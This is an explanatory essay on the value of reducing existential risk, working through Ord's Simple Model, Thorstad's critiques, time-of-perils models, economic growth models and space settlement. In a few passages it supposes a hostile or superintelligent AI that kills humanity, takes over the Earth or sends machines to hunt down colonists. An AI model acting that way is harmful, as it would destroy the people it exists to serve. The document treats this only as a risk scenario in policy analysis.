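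For example, suppose there is a 60% chance that humanity will die out this century whatever anyone does. Otherwise it survives, and the tenth century from now is decisive. A donation today does 1 unit of good in either case, while the same donation made in that later century would do 1,000 units. Our century has a 60% chance of being the most influential, because if humanity dies out, there are no later centuries in which anyone can donate. But its expected influence is 1 unit, compared with 400 for the tenth century from now.

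The commenter suggested that a third quantity is even closer to what matters, which is how influential people will *believe* each century to be when they live in it. A future century might offer a great opportunity that nobody notices, and money saved for it would then do no good. We should therefore ask how likely our century is to have the highest expected influence when we judge each century by the knowledge available at its start. The commenter added that the comparison would also have to include, from the beginning, how well resources survive into later centuries.

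MacAskill doesn't think everything depends on the ranking either. In the same post, he wrote that it's plausible we should put significant resources into whatever would be best if we live at the hinge of history, whether our credence in that is 30% or just 0.1%.

In the earlier example with a 10% risk of extinction and a million centuries to follow, the chance that our century ranks first is just over 10% whether or not anyone can prevent the extinction. But the expected stake depends on how much of the risk people can prevent. It is about 100,000 centuries if they can prevent all of it, and about 10,000 if they can prevent only one percentage point because the other nine come from disasters that nobody could stop. If they can't prevent any of it, there is almost nothing to gain by acting.

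## What reducing risk is worth if risk stays high

In *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, Ord (2014) proposed a simple way to calculate the value of preventing extinction without knowing which century is the most influential. He concluded that the value of reducing existential risk is "large, but not overwhelming", and used the model to show what else someone would have to assume to make it vast.

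In *The expected value of the long-term future*, Sittler (2018; now Tom Adamczewski) worked through the model in Ord's unpublished draft in detail and extended it. Thorstad then built *High risk, low reward* around this model, which he calls the Simple Model.

### The Simple Model

The model assumes that every century of human life has the same value, v, and that every century carries the same risk of catastrophe, r. It also treats every catastrophe as extinction. A century counts only if humanity survives it, and the chances of surviving each one add up to (1 − r)/r, as before:

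value of the world = v(1 − r)/r

With a 20% risk this gives the familiar four centuries.

Now suppose that an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and has no effect on later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises from 1 − r to 1 − (1 − f)r, an increase of fr. If humanity survives, it gets this century and an expected (1 − r)/r centuries after it, which together are worth v/r. The value of the action is therefore

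fr × v/r = fv

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. Cutting it from 20% to 18% raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, with five centuries at stake, so the gain is a tenth of a century. Cutting it from 0.2% to 0.18% raises the chance of survival by only 0.02 percentage points, but 500 centuries are at stake, so the gain is the same. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only v, the value of one century.

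In the dilemma's simplest form, this century has a chance r of being the last, and humanity would then lose v/r, so the expected loss is v whatever r is. Sittler quotes Ord's remark that "there is no sweet spot between these extremes." The uniform prior produced a similar cancellation, but this one comes from survival probabilities alone, so rejecting the uniform prior doesn't remove it.

Reducing this century's risk can still be worth a lot if risk stays high. If a century contains ten billion lives, a 1% relative reduction in this century's risk is worth about 100 million lives. Greaves and MacAskill use $4,000 as the cost of saving a life with bednets, and at that rate the reduction would justify spending $400 billion. But a relative reduction of one trillionth is worth only a hundredth of a life, and Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more. Ord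 thought the benefit roughly matched the difficulty, because halving a century's risk might mean giving up new technologies or living with much stronger surveillance.

The result depends on measuring the reduction as a fraction of the risk. If an action instead removes one percentage point of risk, its value is 0.01v/r, which is a twentieth of a century's value when the risk is 20% and half a century's when it is 2%. By this measure, reducing risk is worth *less* in a more dangerous world. Ord preferred fractions because a percentage point is probably much harder to remove when the risk is already very low.

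That is plausible, but the same effort may not remove the same fraction of the risk everywhere. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, notes that lower background risk might make the remaining risk harder to reduce. If a society facing a 20% risk has neglected cheap precautions that a safer society has already taken, the same money could remove a larger fraction of the risk there, and high risk would favour acting after all. The total gain would still be at most one century.

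### Why a vast future needs a tiny risk

People who think preventing extinction is overwhelmingly important often rely on an even simpler formula, which Ord called the trivial model. It multiplies the value of humanity reaching its full potential, A, by the chance of avoiding catastrophe, 1 − R, where R is the total risk over all of the future. Because A is immense, even a tiny reduction in R seems to be worth more than anything else. Sittler warns that it is easy to mistake R for the risk this century.

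In his best-known calculation, Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any time for the next billion years, or 10¹⁶ lives. He concluded that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point was worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad objects that this is a reduction in *cumulative* risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at least once in the whole period. A billion years is ten million centuries, and if the risk per century is a constant r, the chance of surviving all of them is (1 − r)^10,000,000.

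To have an even chance of lasting that long, humanity needs

r ≈ ln 2 / 10,000,000 ≈ 0.00000007

or about 7 in 100 million per century. This is almost three million times lower than 20%. Even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long requires a risk of less than about two in a million per century. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives the example of a 0.001% risk every thousand years, which sounds negligible but leaves only a 0.0045% chance of surviving for a billion years.

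In the Simple Model, with Bostrom's population of a billion and a 20% risk in every century, taking a millionth of a percentage point off this century's risk is worth about 50 lives. Gaining Bostrom's 100 million lives would require cutting this century's risk by a tenth, or two percentage points. If the risk is only 7 in 100 million per century, a millionth of a percentage point is about a seventh of it, and removing that much is worth roughly what Bostrom said. His calculation is therefore about right for a world that is already extremely safe.

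If later centuries will be safe anyway, even a small reduction in risk now is valuable because it raises the chance of a vast future. People today don't have to make the next ten million centuries safe by themselves. But it is a mistake to combine a high risk with a vast future without explaining why the risk won't continue.

Thorstad finds the same mistake in a widely cited study of biosecurity by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by a relative 1%, and assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. At their highest risk estimate, 2% per century, the programme costs about 13 cents per year of life saved. But a 2% risk in every century would leave an expected future of only 49 centuries, not the 10,000 they assumed.

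When Thorstad includes a total risk of 20% per century from all causes, the cost rises to $50 per year of life if the programme reduces biological risk in every century, and to $250 if it reduces it only in this century. His benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100. The programme might still be worth funding, but it no longer looks hundreds of times better than the alternatives.

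### When later centuries are worth more

The Simple Model gives every century the same value, although later centuries might have more people, living longer and better lives. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad lets the value of each century grow over time. Under linear growth, the tenth century is worth ten times v, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv/r. Under quadratic growth, the tenth century is worth a hundred times v, and the same cut is worth fv(2 − r)/r². An appendix adds cubic growth, with the tenth century worth a thousand times v. The table shows what a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth in each case.

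| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | about 5 million v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | about 75 million v | about 75 billion v |

Growth makes reducing risk more valuable at every level of risk, but the increase is far larger when risk is low, because growth puts most of the value in late centuries, which a high-risk world will probably never reach. Under linear growth, reducing risk is a thousand times more valuable when the risk is 0.02% than when it is 20%. Under cubic growth, it is about a billion times more valuable.

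Cubic growth might come from settling space at a fixed speed in every direction. Thorstad doubts that a civilisation would expand so single-mindedly for so long, and points out that the expansion would have to begin soon to make much difference in a high-risk world.

The appendix also considers value that grows by a fixed percentage each century. If growth and risk are both 20% per century, a 10% cut in risk is worth 0.6v, and if both are 1%, it is worth about 10v, much as under linear growth. But if value grows fast enough to outpace the risk, each century adds more to the expected total than the one before, and the sum becomes infinite.

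The growth rates in Thorstad's examples are very low by recent standards, since 20% per century is less than 0.2% a year. He quotes a forecast that income per person will grow by 2.1% a year this century. If value grew at that rate, it would increase about eightfold every century, and the sum would be infinite for any risk below about 87%. Sittler similarly points out that a population that doubled every century would cancel out even a 50% risk. The world's population has more than tripled in the last hundred years.

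Thorstad replies that growth like this can't last. At 2.1% a year, average income would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries. He also doubts that someone a million times richer is a million times better off. Sittler adds that, in the long run, physics limits a civilisation to at most cubic growth, because it spreads outwards in a sphere.

However, growth doesn't have to last forever to undermine Thorstad's conclusion. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad's forum post presenting the argument, suggested logistic growth, which is very fast for a time and then levels off near a physical limit. The commenter thought a future century could be worth at least a billion times as much as this one, based on how little of the Sun's energy people now use.

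Suppose that each century is worth v at first, that the value later jumps to a billion v per century, and that the risk stays at 20% per century. If the jump comes after ten centuries, humanity has an 11% chance of reaching it, and a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about ten million v. If the jump comes after fifty centuries, the cut is worth about 1,400v, and if it comes after a hundred, the cut is worth hardly more than the 0.1v it would be worth without any jump.

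Thorstad replied that he hadn't considered logistic growth explicitly, and that even an astronomically valuable future matters less if we are unlikely to reach it. This reply works if the jump in value is a hundred centuries away, but not if it is ten centuries away. So the stakes can be enormous even if risk stays high, provided that the future becomes enormously better soon. This is the biggest gap in Thorstad's argument that anyone who believes the risk is high now must also believe that it will fall.

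*How bad would human extinction be?* (Muñoz Morán, 2023) covers 20 combinations of risk and growth, including logistic growth. The accompanying technical report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, generalises the Simple Model to let risk and value follow any path, and measures time in years instead of centuries. One set of results assumes a constant annual risk that adds up to about 20% per century, and an action that cuts this risk by 0.01% of its level for five years.

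This action is worth about four hours of the present world if value never grows, a day under linear growth, nine days under quadratic growth, four months under cubic growth and 180 years under logistic growth. The risk is the same in all five cases, so the growth assumption alone changes the value by a factor of more than 300,000. Muñoz Morán warns that there is very little data to choose between such scenarios and that nobody should have much confidence in any single estimate.

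The value of a century could also fall. Thorstad cites the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, who project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. That equals two or three centuries of ten billion lives each. In that case, raising the birth rate could increase the size of the future more than preventing extinction would. Thorstad suggests that populations of digital minds might be much more likely to expand than human ones, if their designers gave them that goal.

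### Reducing risk in later centuries

Some actions taken now might reduce risk for longer than a century. According to Sittler, Ord's examples are basic research on existential risk, stable institutions for dealing with new risks, and lessons from nuclear arms control that people could apply to later dangers.

In the Simple Model, removing all risk for the next N centuries is worth N times v, the value of one century. An intervention would therefore have to remove all risk for a million centuries to be worth a million v. *High risk, low reward* treats this as implausible, because an institution founded today would have to survive, or keep producing successors, for millions of years.

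Even a permanent reduction can be worth surprisingly little. If an action cuts the risk by a fraction f in every century, its value is

f/(1 − f) × v/r

If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in every century lowers it to 18% and raises the expected length of the future from 4 centuries to about 4.56. Cutting it by 90% lowers it to 2% and raises the expected length to 49 centuries. Removing all risk forever would be worth an infinite amount, but Thorstad knows of no proposal that could do this.

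Muñoz Morán finds that extending a risk reduction adds less value per year the longer it already lasts. In the case with constant risk and no growth, making a reduction last 50 years instead of one increases its value about 47-fold. Making it last 500 years increases its value about 300-fold, but 2,000 years only about 440-fold, because humanity will probably not be around to benefit from most of the extra time. Muñoz Morán suspects that few actions reduce risk for more than 50 years. Political and technological changes tend to erode their effects, and somebody else might have done the same thing a few years later.

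Generations would also have trouble cooperating to reduce risk. If this century runs a 10% risk and the long-run average has to be one in a million, Thorstad calculates that a hundred thousand later generations would have to run no risk to make up for it. Each generation would bear most of the burden of its own precautions but get only a small part of the benefit, and it could not punish careless later generations.

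### Catastrophes short of extinction

Thorstad assumes that the world would have zero value after an existential catastrophe, partly because many of the estimates he criticises rely on the same assumption, and partly because on many views such a world might contain comparatively little value. He says in a footnote to *High risk, low reward* that relaxing the assumption would not make reducing risk more important.

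For permanent catastrophes, a simple calculation mostly supports him. Suppose humanity has a 20% chance each century of falling into a permanent tyranny, in which a century is worth half of v. Preventing this in the current century gains five free centuries on average, each better than a century of tyranny by half of v. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is then worth 0.05v, half as much as if the danger were extinction. If life under the tyranny were as bad as life now is good, the cut would be worth 0.2v. As long as humanity will eventually fall into the tyranny anyway, the stakes are astronomical only if the tyranny is vastly worse than the present is good.

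The assumption matters more for the number put into the model. Thorstad sets the risk of extinction at 20%, but some of the estimates behind that figure, including Ord's one in six, also cover catastrophes that people would survive. *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that a nuclear war might kill most people but probably not everyone, and that the survivors' descendants could live for a very long time after civilisation collapsed. If only a quarter of the 20% is a risk of extinction, humanity can expect 19 more centuries instead of four. Actions that affect how well people live in that time, such as cutting greenhouse gas emissions, would then matter for longer.

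Another assumption in the models is that v is positive. Sittler considers the possibility that most future lives will be bad, perhaps because powerful people neglect the suffering of animals or other powerless beings. Prolonging the future would then do harm, and improving it would be a better aim.

### Does the risk stay constant?

Sittler contrasts two pictures of where the danger comes from. In one, a few causes, such as pandemics and wars between major powers, account for most of it. A civilisation that survived for a thousand centuries would almost certainly have dealt with those causes, so its risk by then should be low. In the other, from Bostrom, inventing new technologies is like drawing balls from an urn, and a black ball destroys civilisation. If the urn never runs out, surviving every draw so far doesn't make the next one safe. Even if the urn does run out, civilisation might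 not survive that long. If 500 technologies each carry a 1% risk, the chance of surviving them all is less than 1%.

Other dangers might come only once. The main example in *Extinction risk and longtermism* is superintelligent AI, which might kill everyone when it arrives but might pose no lasting danger if people survive. In that case, treating it as a continuing risk, like that of an asteroid strike, would exaggerate the long-run danger.

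To value an action now, we need to compare this century's risk with the risk that comes later. If the risk is r₁ this century and r₂ in every later one, surviving this century is worth v/r₂, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

fv × r₁/r₂

The Simple Model is the special case in which risk is the same this century and in every later one. Risk could also rise, for example if new weapons eventually gave attackers a decisive advantage over defenders. If risk were 20% this century, halving it for this century alone would be worth half a century if risk in every later century were also 20%, a quarter of a century if it were 40%, and fifty centuries if it were 0.2%.

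## What reducing risk is worth if the danger soon passes

Most people who think humanity is in great danger also believe we live in a time of perils, meaning that the danger will pass. If they are right, our time can be pivotal, because humanity could have a vast future if it survives the present danger.

*High risk, low reward* treats the hypothesis that the danger will soon pass as the best way to reconcile high existential risk with the claim that reducing it has astronomical value. Thorstad extends the Simple Model to find out how soon the danger would have to pass, and how safe the world would have to become afterwards, for that claim to hold.

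### The time-of-perils model

Suppose humanity faces a risk r in each of the next T centuries, counting this one, and a much lower post-peril risk in every century after that. Let V_SAFE be the value of the future from the moment the danger ends. Putting the lower risk into the Simple Model gives a V_SAFE of 99 centuries if post-peril risk is 1%, 999 centuries if it is 0.1%, and 9,999 centuries if it is 0.01%.

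As before, an action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving the century by fr. We then need to know what survival is worth. If humanity survives, it gets this century and a chance at each of the other dangerous ones, which together are worth

v[1 + (1 − r) + … + (1 − r)ᵀ⁻¹] = v[1 − (1 − r)ᵀ]/r

It also gets a chance of reaching safety. There are T − 1 dangerous centuries still to survive, so that chance is (1 − r)ᵀ⁻¹, and it is worth (1 − r)ᵀ⁻¹ × V_SAFE. Multiplying both amounts by fr gives the value of the action:

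fv[1 − (1 − r)ᵀ] + r(1 − r)ᵀ⁻¹ × f × V_SAFE

The part before the plus sign is the value the action adds during the dangerous period. It is less than fv, the action's value in the Simple Model, so it can't exceed the value of one century. The part after the plus sign is the value the action adds by making a safe future more likely, and only this part can be astronomically large. If only this century is dangerous (T = 1), the formula reduces to fv multiplied by the ratio of present to later risk, as in the simpler case of a single drop in risk.

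The table shows what a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth if the risk is 20% throughout the dangerous period.

| Post-peril risk | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 20 | T = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |
| Chance of reaching safety | 64% | 33% | 11% | 1.2% | 0.001% |

(The prose of Thorstad's penultimate draft gives 160 centuries for a two-century danger and a post-peril risk of 0.1%, but the draft's own formula and table give 16.)

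If the danger lasts only two centuries, each tenfold drop in post-peril risk makes the action about ten times more valuable. If the danger lasts fifty centuries, humanity has only about a one in 70,000 chance of surviving until it ends, so post-peril risk hardly affects the action's value. The action is then worth no more than if the danger never ended.

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and a long, happy life is likely to follow, it makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving the weekend. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to make the time they have left, about four days on average, as happy as possible.

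In the Simple Model, a 10% cut in risk is worth the same at any level of risk, but in a short time of perils it can be worth more when risk is higher. With two dangerous centuries and a post-peril risk of 0.01%, the cut is worth about 10v if the risk is 1% per century, 160v if it is 20%, and 250v if it is 50%. Above 50%, the value falls because humanity becomes too unlikely to survive the second century.

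The value of a safer future is greatest when the risk per century, r, equals 1/T, where T is the number of centuries the danger lasts. That is 50% for a danger lasting two centuries and 2% for one lasting fifty. Ord found no such peak in the Simple Model. Someone who thinks the risk is 20% per century must therefore expect the danger to end within a few centuries for this value to be large, but at 2% it can last much longer.

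They also need a reason to expect the danger to end. Thorstad points out that people usually think risk is high because new technologies have given humanity unprecedented destructive power. Future technologies will probably be even more powerful, so by the same reasoning risk should rise. Risk would have to fall 2,000-fold to get from 20% to the table's 0.01%. He examines three reasons it might fall, and sets aside the possibility that AI will end the danger.

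### Growing wiser

Sagan thought humanity was in danger because it had become powerful without becoming equally wise. Ord takes up this idea in *The Precipice* and treats humanity as a single agent still in its infancy. As it matures, it may acquire what he calls civilisational virtues, including patience, prudence and unity, even if the average person becomes no more patient or prudent. Bostrom is more cautious and says only that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century.

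Thorstad objects that none of this explains why wisdom should grow quickly, or how it would make the world hundreds or thousands of times safer. He considers unity as an example. Several countries contain more than 5% of the world's population, and two contain more than 15%. A world government would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as one of these countries, and so at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. Thorstad thinks this increase is far too small.

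But this calculation measures only how much more a world government would care about extinction, and the risk itself could fall by much more. Two countries racing to build a dangerous weapon may both take risks that neither would take without a rival. If they united, they would have no reason to race, even if their leaders cared no more about humanity than before. It is much harder to see why the world would unite within a century or two, or why a world government would not become a permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

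Patience has similar problems. Some countries have appointed commissioners to protect future generations, or held citizens' assemblies to represent them. Thorstad accepts that such institutions help, particularly with climate change, but doubts they could persuade an impatient public to make great sacrifices for people in the far future. He expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are.

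People's understanding of these dangers has improved. MacAskill notes that the idea of nuclear winter dates only from the 1980s, and that scientists reached a consensus on human-caused climate change between the 1970s and the 1990s. However, people who think risk is high now generally think it rose during the twentieth century. Understanding can grow quickly, but so far it hasn't kept up with the danger.

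### Growing richer

People might also buy safety once they can afford it, even if they become no wiser. Economists have proposed a similar pattern for pollution, called the environmental Kuznets curve. Poor countries pollute more as they grow, because they badly need the goods their factories produce. Once they are rich, more goods matter less to them and a clean environment matters more, so pollution falls.

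Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, applied this idea to human survival. In the model, some workers produce consumption goods and others produce safety, and each sector has its own technology. If C is the amount of consumption and H the amount of safety, existential risk is

risk = constant × Cᵋ × H⁻ᵝ

where ε is how strongly consumption raises risk and β is how strongly safety lowers it. As society gets richer, extra consumption adds less to people's lives, and they have more to lose by dying. The best policy is then to move more and more workers into safety. Aschenbrenner proved that, under certain conditions, this drives risk towards zero fast enough to give humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years. Risk may first rise for several centuries. If it grows too quickly with the size of the economy, and research brings rapidly diminishing returns,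 no policy can prevent an eventual catastrophe.

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad called this probably the best argument for the hypothesis, but raised two main objections. One is that consumption isn't what most pessimists fear. They worry about engineered pathogens and advanced AI, which come from technological progress. In the model, technology improves both sectors, so results about consumption may not apply to it. Safety technology can also be dangerous. A system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could deflect them towards it, and Ord thinks developing one would do more harm than good.

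The other objection is that the model describes the best possible policy, while real governments have reasons to do much less. Each country gets only part of the benefit of making the world safer, so each would prefer to leave the work to others. Politicians who face an election in a few years also have little to gain from preventing disasters centuries away.

A later version of the model answers the first objection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, let technology itself create the danger:

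risk = constant × Aᵅ × xᵝ

Here A is the level of technology, which also determines how much people could consume, and x is the fraction of that amount they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for precautions or by banning dangerous ways of producing things. If they give up nothing, risk rises with every advance in technology, but under the best policy it rises at first and then falls.

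This happens because giving up consumption hurts less as people get richer. In the paper's main simulation, people today could consume about nine times what they would need for life to be just worth living. Under the simulation's formula for wellbeing, giving up half of that consumption would lower their wellbeing by about a fifth. Giving up half would lower the wellbeing of people a hundred times richer by only about 1.4%.

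The result depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines as people consume more, which economists measure with a parameter called γ. If γ is greater than 1, the best policy reduces risk fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. Otherwise, it reduces risk too slowly or by too little, and catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, in line with common estimates.

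The simulation begins in 1949, around when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. In it, today's risk is 0.1% a year and starts to fall in about 2049. Leaving aside natural disasters, the simulation gives humanity about a 65% chance of surviving from now on.

The danger passes very slowly, however. Under the paper's long-run formula with the simulation's values, risk falls by about 0.4% a year, so it would take more than a thousand years to fall to a hundredth of its peak. Humanity is much more likely to survive a long time of perils if the danger shrinks along the way. Thorstad's table gives humanity only an 11% chance of reaching safety when the danger lasts a thousand years, but it assumes the risk stays at 20% per century throughout. In the simulation, risk peaks at about 16% per century and then declines.

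The simulation also provides a reply to Thorstad's doubts about patience. Its policymaker values the future 2% less for each year of delay, so people centuries from now count for almost nothing. Safety still improves, because a permanent increase in wealth affects policy much as caring more about the future does. The model therefore doesn't require humanity to acquire patience, one of Ord's civilisational virtues.

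It still requires good policy, which was Thorstad's other objection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this, and cite research by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that governments do far too little about existential risk even if they care mainly about people alive today. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models the effect of advanced AI on growth and extinction, similarly says that risk will follow this curve unless something prevents it, such as a lack of coordination.

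A comment under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, identified the most serious obstacle. Countries may build dangerous technologies because they fear being conquered, and they may go on fearing this however rich they become. Wealth makes safety easier to afford, but that helps much less when two rivals each believe that the more cautious one will lose.

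The model also assumes that people could make the world safer by keeping their consumption constant and spending everything they gain from new technology on safety. If new technologies create danger faster than this spending can remove it, catastrophe is certain unless consumption falls to nothing, and Thorstad's example of asteroid deflection becomes a problem again.

The model also requires technology to keep improving. If progress stopped a thousand years from now, risk in the simulation would stay at about 0.28% per century, and the expected future would last about 360 centuries. That is far longer than the four centuries expected in Thorstad's dangerous world, but far shorter than the million centuries that make the future seem astronomically valuable.

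Stopping technological progress sooner would be worse. If it stopped today, the risk would stay at its present level for ever, so humanity would eventually die out. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that jumping ahead ten years would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity would skip ten dangerous years. This assumes that the danger comes from *having* dangerous technologies. If the danger comes from inventing them, faster progress could make survival either more or less likely. In a newer version of the paper (2025), they conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and could easily be high.

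### Settling other worlds

Sagan thought that a civilisation has to spread into space to survive. The more places people live, the more separate disasters it would take to kill everyone.

Thorstad replies that settling other planets would protect people mainly from natural disasters, which make up very little of the risk. Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at one in 10,000, compared with a total risk of one in six. Settling other planets might also help with climate change, but Ord puts that risk at only one in a thousand. Most of the remaining risk comes from engineered pathogens and AI. Thorstad thinks an AI system able to take over the Earth could probably also defeat a few colonists on Mars, and people able to spread a deadly pathogen across one planet could probably carry it to the next. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning before a disaster reached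 them, but building them will take many thousands of years.

Natural risk would matter more if people had already dealt with the dangers they create themselves. A natural risk of one in 10,000 per century equals the lowest post-peril risk in Thorstad's table. At that level, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth at most 160 centuries if the time of perils lasts two centuries. To make the future much longer, people would also have to protect themselves from natural disasters. Living on many planets is one way to do that, so space settlement could greatly lengthen a safe future even if it did nothing to end the time of perils.

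In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) argues that settling space could also help to end the dangerous period. War between distant planets would be slow, difficult and probably pointless, much as war between Europe and the Americas once was. Countries that have little to do with each other, like Bolivia and Bhutan, rarely have anything to fight about.

Rendall accepts that dangerous ideas and computer programs could travel between planets at the speed of light, but someone would have to receive them. Some settlers would probably leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to protect humanity from extinction, and would deliberately cut off contact. Others might give up modern technology. Humanity could still have a vast future if most settlements died out but a few of these isolated ones survived.

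How much this helps depends on whether disasters strike the settlements separately. Suppose there are ten, and each has a 20% chance of dying out in a given century. If these risks are independent, the chance that all ten die out is about one in ten million. But if there is also a 1% chance of a disaster that wipes out every settlement, the total risk is at least 1%, and ten more settlements would make almost no difference. In Thorstad's table, 1% is the highest risk considered for the period after the time of perils. At that level, a 10% cut in risk is worth only 1.6 centuries, even if the time of perils is short.

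Rendall's isolated settlements are supposed to escape such shared disasters, but commenters on *Space settlement and the time of perils* doubted that they would. One pointed out that a hostile AI wouldn't need anyone to receive a message, because it could send machines to kill the colonists, and a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. Rendall replied that an attacker would need strange motives to pursue hermits across the solar system, and that distance should favour the defenders. The commenter answered that the same question about motives arises on Earth, and that an AI that wanted to turn everything available into computing power would have the same reason to attack a colony on Pluto as an isolated island.

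Another commenter argued that more settlements could raise the risk, since each might invent something that could destroy all the others, and no government could supervise people many light years apart. Others disagreed about how self-sufficient settlements would be. Living anywhere else in the solar system requires advanced technology, so a colony might depend on supplies from Earth for a long time. But a colony whose people could outlast a pandemic or a nuclear winter and then return to Earth would already provide some protection.

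Timing may be the biggest problem. If risk is 20% per century, humanity has about an 11% chance of surviving to build independent settlements if they are a thousand years away, and almost no chance if they are five thousand years away. Settlements could end a time of perils only if people build them soon, or if the danger is much lower than most pessimists believe.

### The chance of living in the dangerous centuries

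Even if one of these arguments succeeds, the hypothesis still implies that we live in the few dangerous centuries of a very long history, which is very unlikely under the uniform prior.

Suppose the danger lasts two centuries and is followed by exactly 1,000 safe centuries. This future is worth about as much as one with a post-peril risk of 0.1%, so a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 16 centuries. The prior chance that we live in the two most dangerous centuries of such a long future is about two in a thousand. Under this hypothesis, humanity has a 64% chance of reaching that future, so the hypothesis can have a prior of at most about 0.3%. Multiplying this prior by 16 centuries gives only a twentieth of a century.

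If the safe period lasts 10,000 centuries, the same cut is worth about 160 centuries, but the prior is ten times lower, so the result is still a twentieth of a century. The time of perils avoids the cancellation in the Simple Model, but the uniform prior creates another, so before we look at any evidence, assuming a safer and longer future adds nothing to the value of reducing risk.

MacAskill argues that the hinge of history hypothesis is "fishy" as well as improbable. If someone deals a supposedly shuffled pack of cards and they come out in perfect order, we naturally infer that nobody shuffled it. Similarly, if we conclude that we live at the most important time in history, the most likely explanation is that our reasoning is wrong. People notice the importance of their own time more easily than that of other times. More than two thousand years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his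 ruler to unify the country, calling that time "the one moment in 10,000 ages." Those who want more work on extinction risk may also be too ready to believe that the risk is high.

MacAskill nevertheless accepts two kinds of evidence that our time is unusual. The first is that everyone lives on one planet, which he thinks should considerably raise our estimate of our influence. One disaster could reach everyone. Civilisation is also tiny compared with what it might become, so a given amount of money or effort is a large share of the total. And people can communicate with almost anyone immediately, whereas a message to even the nearest star would take four years.

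He then gives several reasons not to overstate this point. Astronomers have found all the near-Earth asteroids more than ten kilometres across, and he thinks humanity would probably survive an impact anyway. Spreading to other planets would do little to protect people from a hostile AI or a permanent worldwide tyranny. Most importantly, people may live mainly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands more years. Even after they settle the rest of the solar system, messages could cross it in hours. Our descendants would therefore share most of these advantages for a very long time.

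MacAskill considers the speed of economic and technological progress the strongest evidence that our time is pivotal. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year, which can't continue for long on a historical scale. Even at 2% a year, the economy in 10,000 years would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. If the future depends on how people handle a few crucial inventions, they are more likely to come across one while technology is changing quickly.

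MacAskill says that if there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of such fast growth, there is at least a 10% chance that we are living in the most influential 10,000 years. That is far higher than the uniform prior. But if the 10% is spread evenly over those hundred centuries, each gets only 0.1%, the bottom of the range he gave in 2019 for our own time.

He concludes that influence will quite possibly peak sometime in the next few thousand years. But he sees no strong reason to think it is peaking now, because the next few centuries will probably share these features. Rapid change even makes some kinds of influence harder, because nobody can plan reliably for a distant future when technology keeps changing unpredictably.

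MacAskill also thinks influence has grown with knowledge. A well-educated European in 1600 believed in witches and werewolves, knew nothing of most existential risks and could have done nothing about the others. That person would have done better to pass their money on to us than to spend it on what seemed important at the time. If knowledge continues to grow, people a few centuries from now may think the same about us. This counts against the view that we are the most influential people, but it also gives some support to Sagan's and Ord's hope that humanity will become wise enough to end the danger.

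Reducing risk now can be valuable even if MacAskill is right about the next few thousand years. Suppose the risk is 1% per century for thirty centuries and 0.01% per century afterwards. Humanity then has a 74% chance of surviving those thirty centuries, and a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 7.5 centuries, even though this century is no more dangerous than the next twenty-nine. If the risk were instead 20% per century for the first thirty, humanity would have about a one in 800 chance of surviving them, and a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth less than half a century.

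## Not knowing whether the danger will pass

Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century if a 20% risk recurs in every century, but it can be worth thousands of centuries if the danger ends soon and a very safe future follows. Nobody knows which of these is true. An expected value has to include every hypothesis, not just the likeliest, and weight each by our credence in it. The hypothesis that the danger ends soon can therefore supply most of the total even if it is probably false.

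### Uncertainty about a constant risk

Suppose someone is sure that risk is the same in every century, but thinks it is equally likely to be 20% or 0.01%. A 20% risk leaves an expected future of four centuries and a 0.01% risk leaves 9,999, so the expected future overall is about 5,000 centuries. Averaging the risks first would give about 10%, and wrongly suggest an expected future of only nine centuries.

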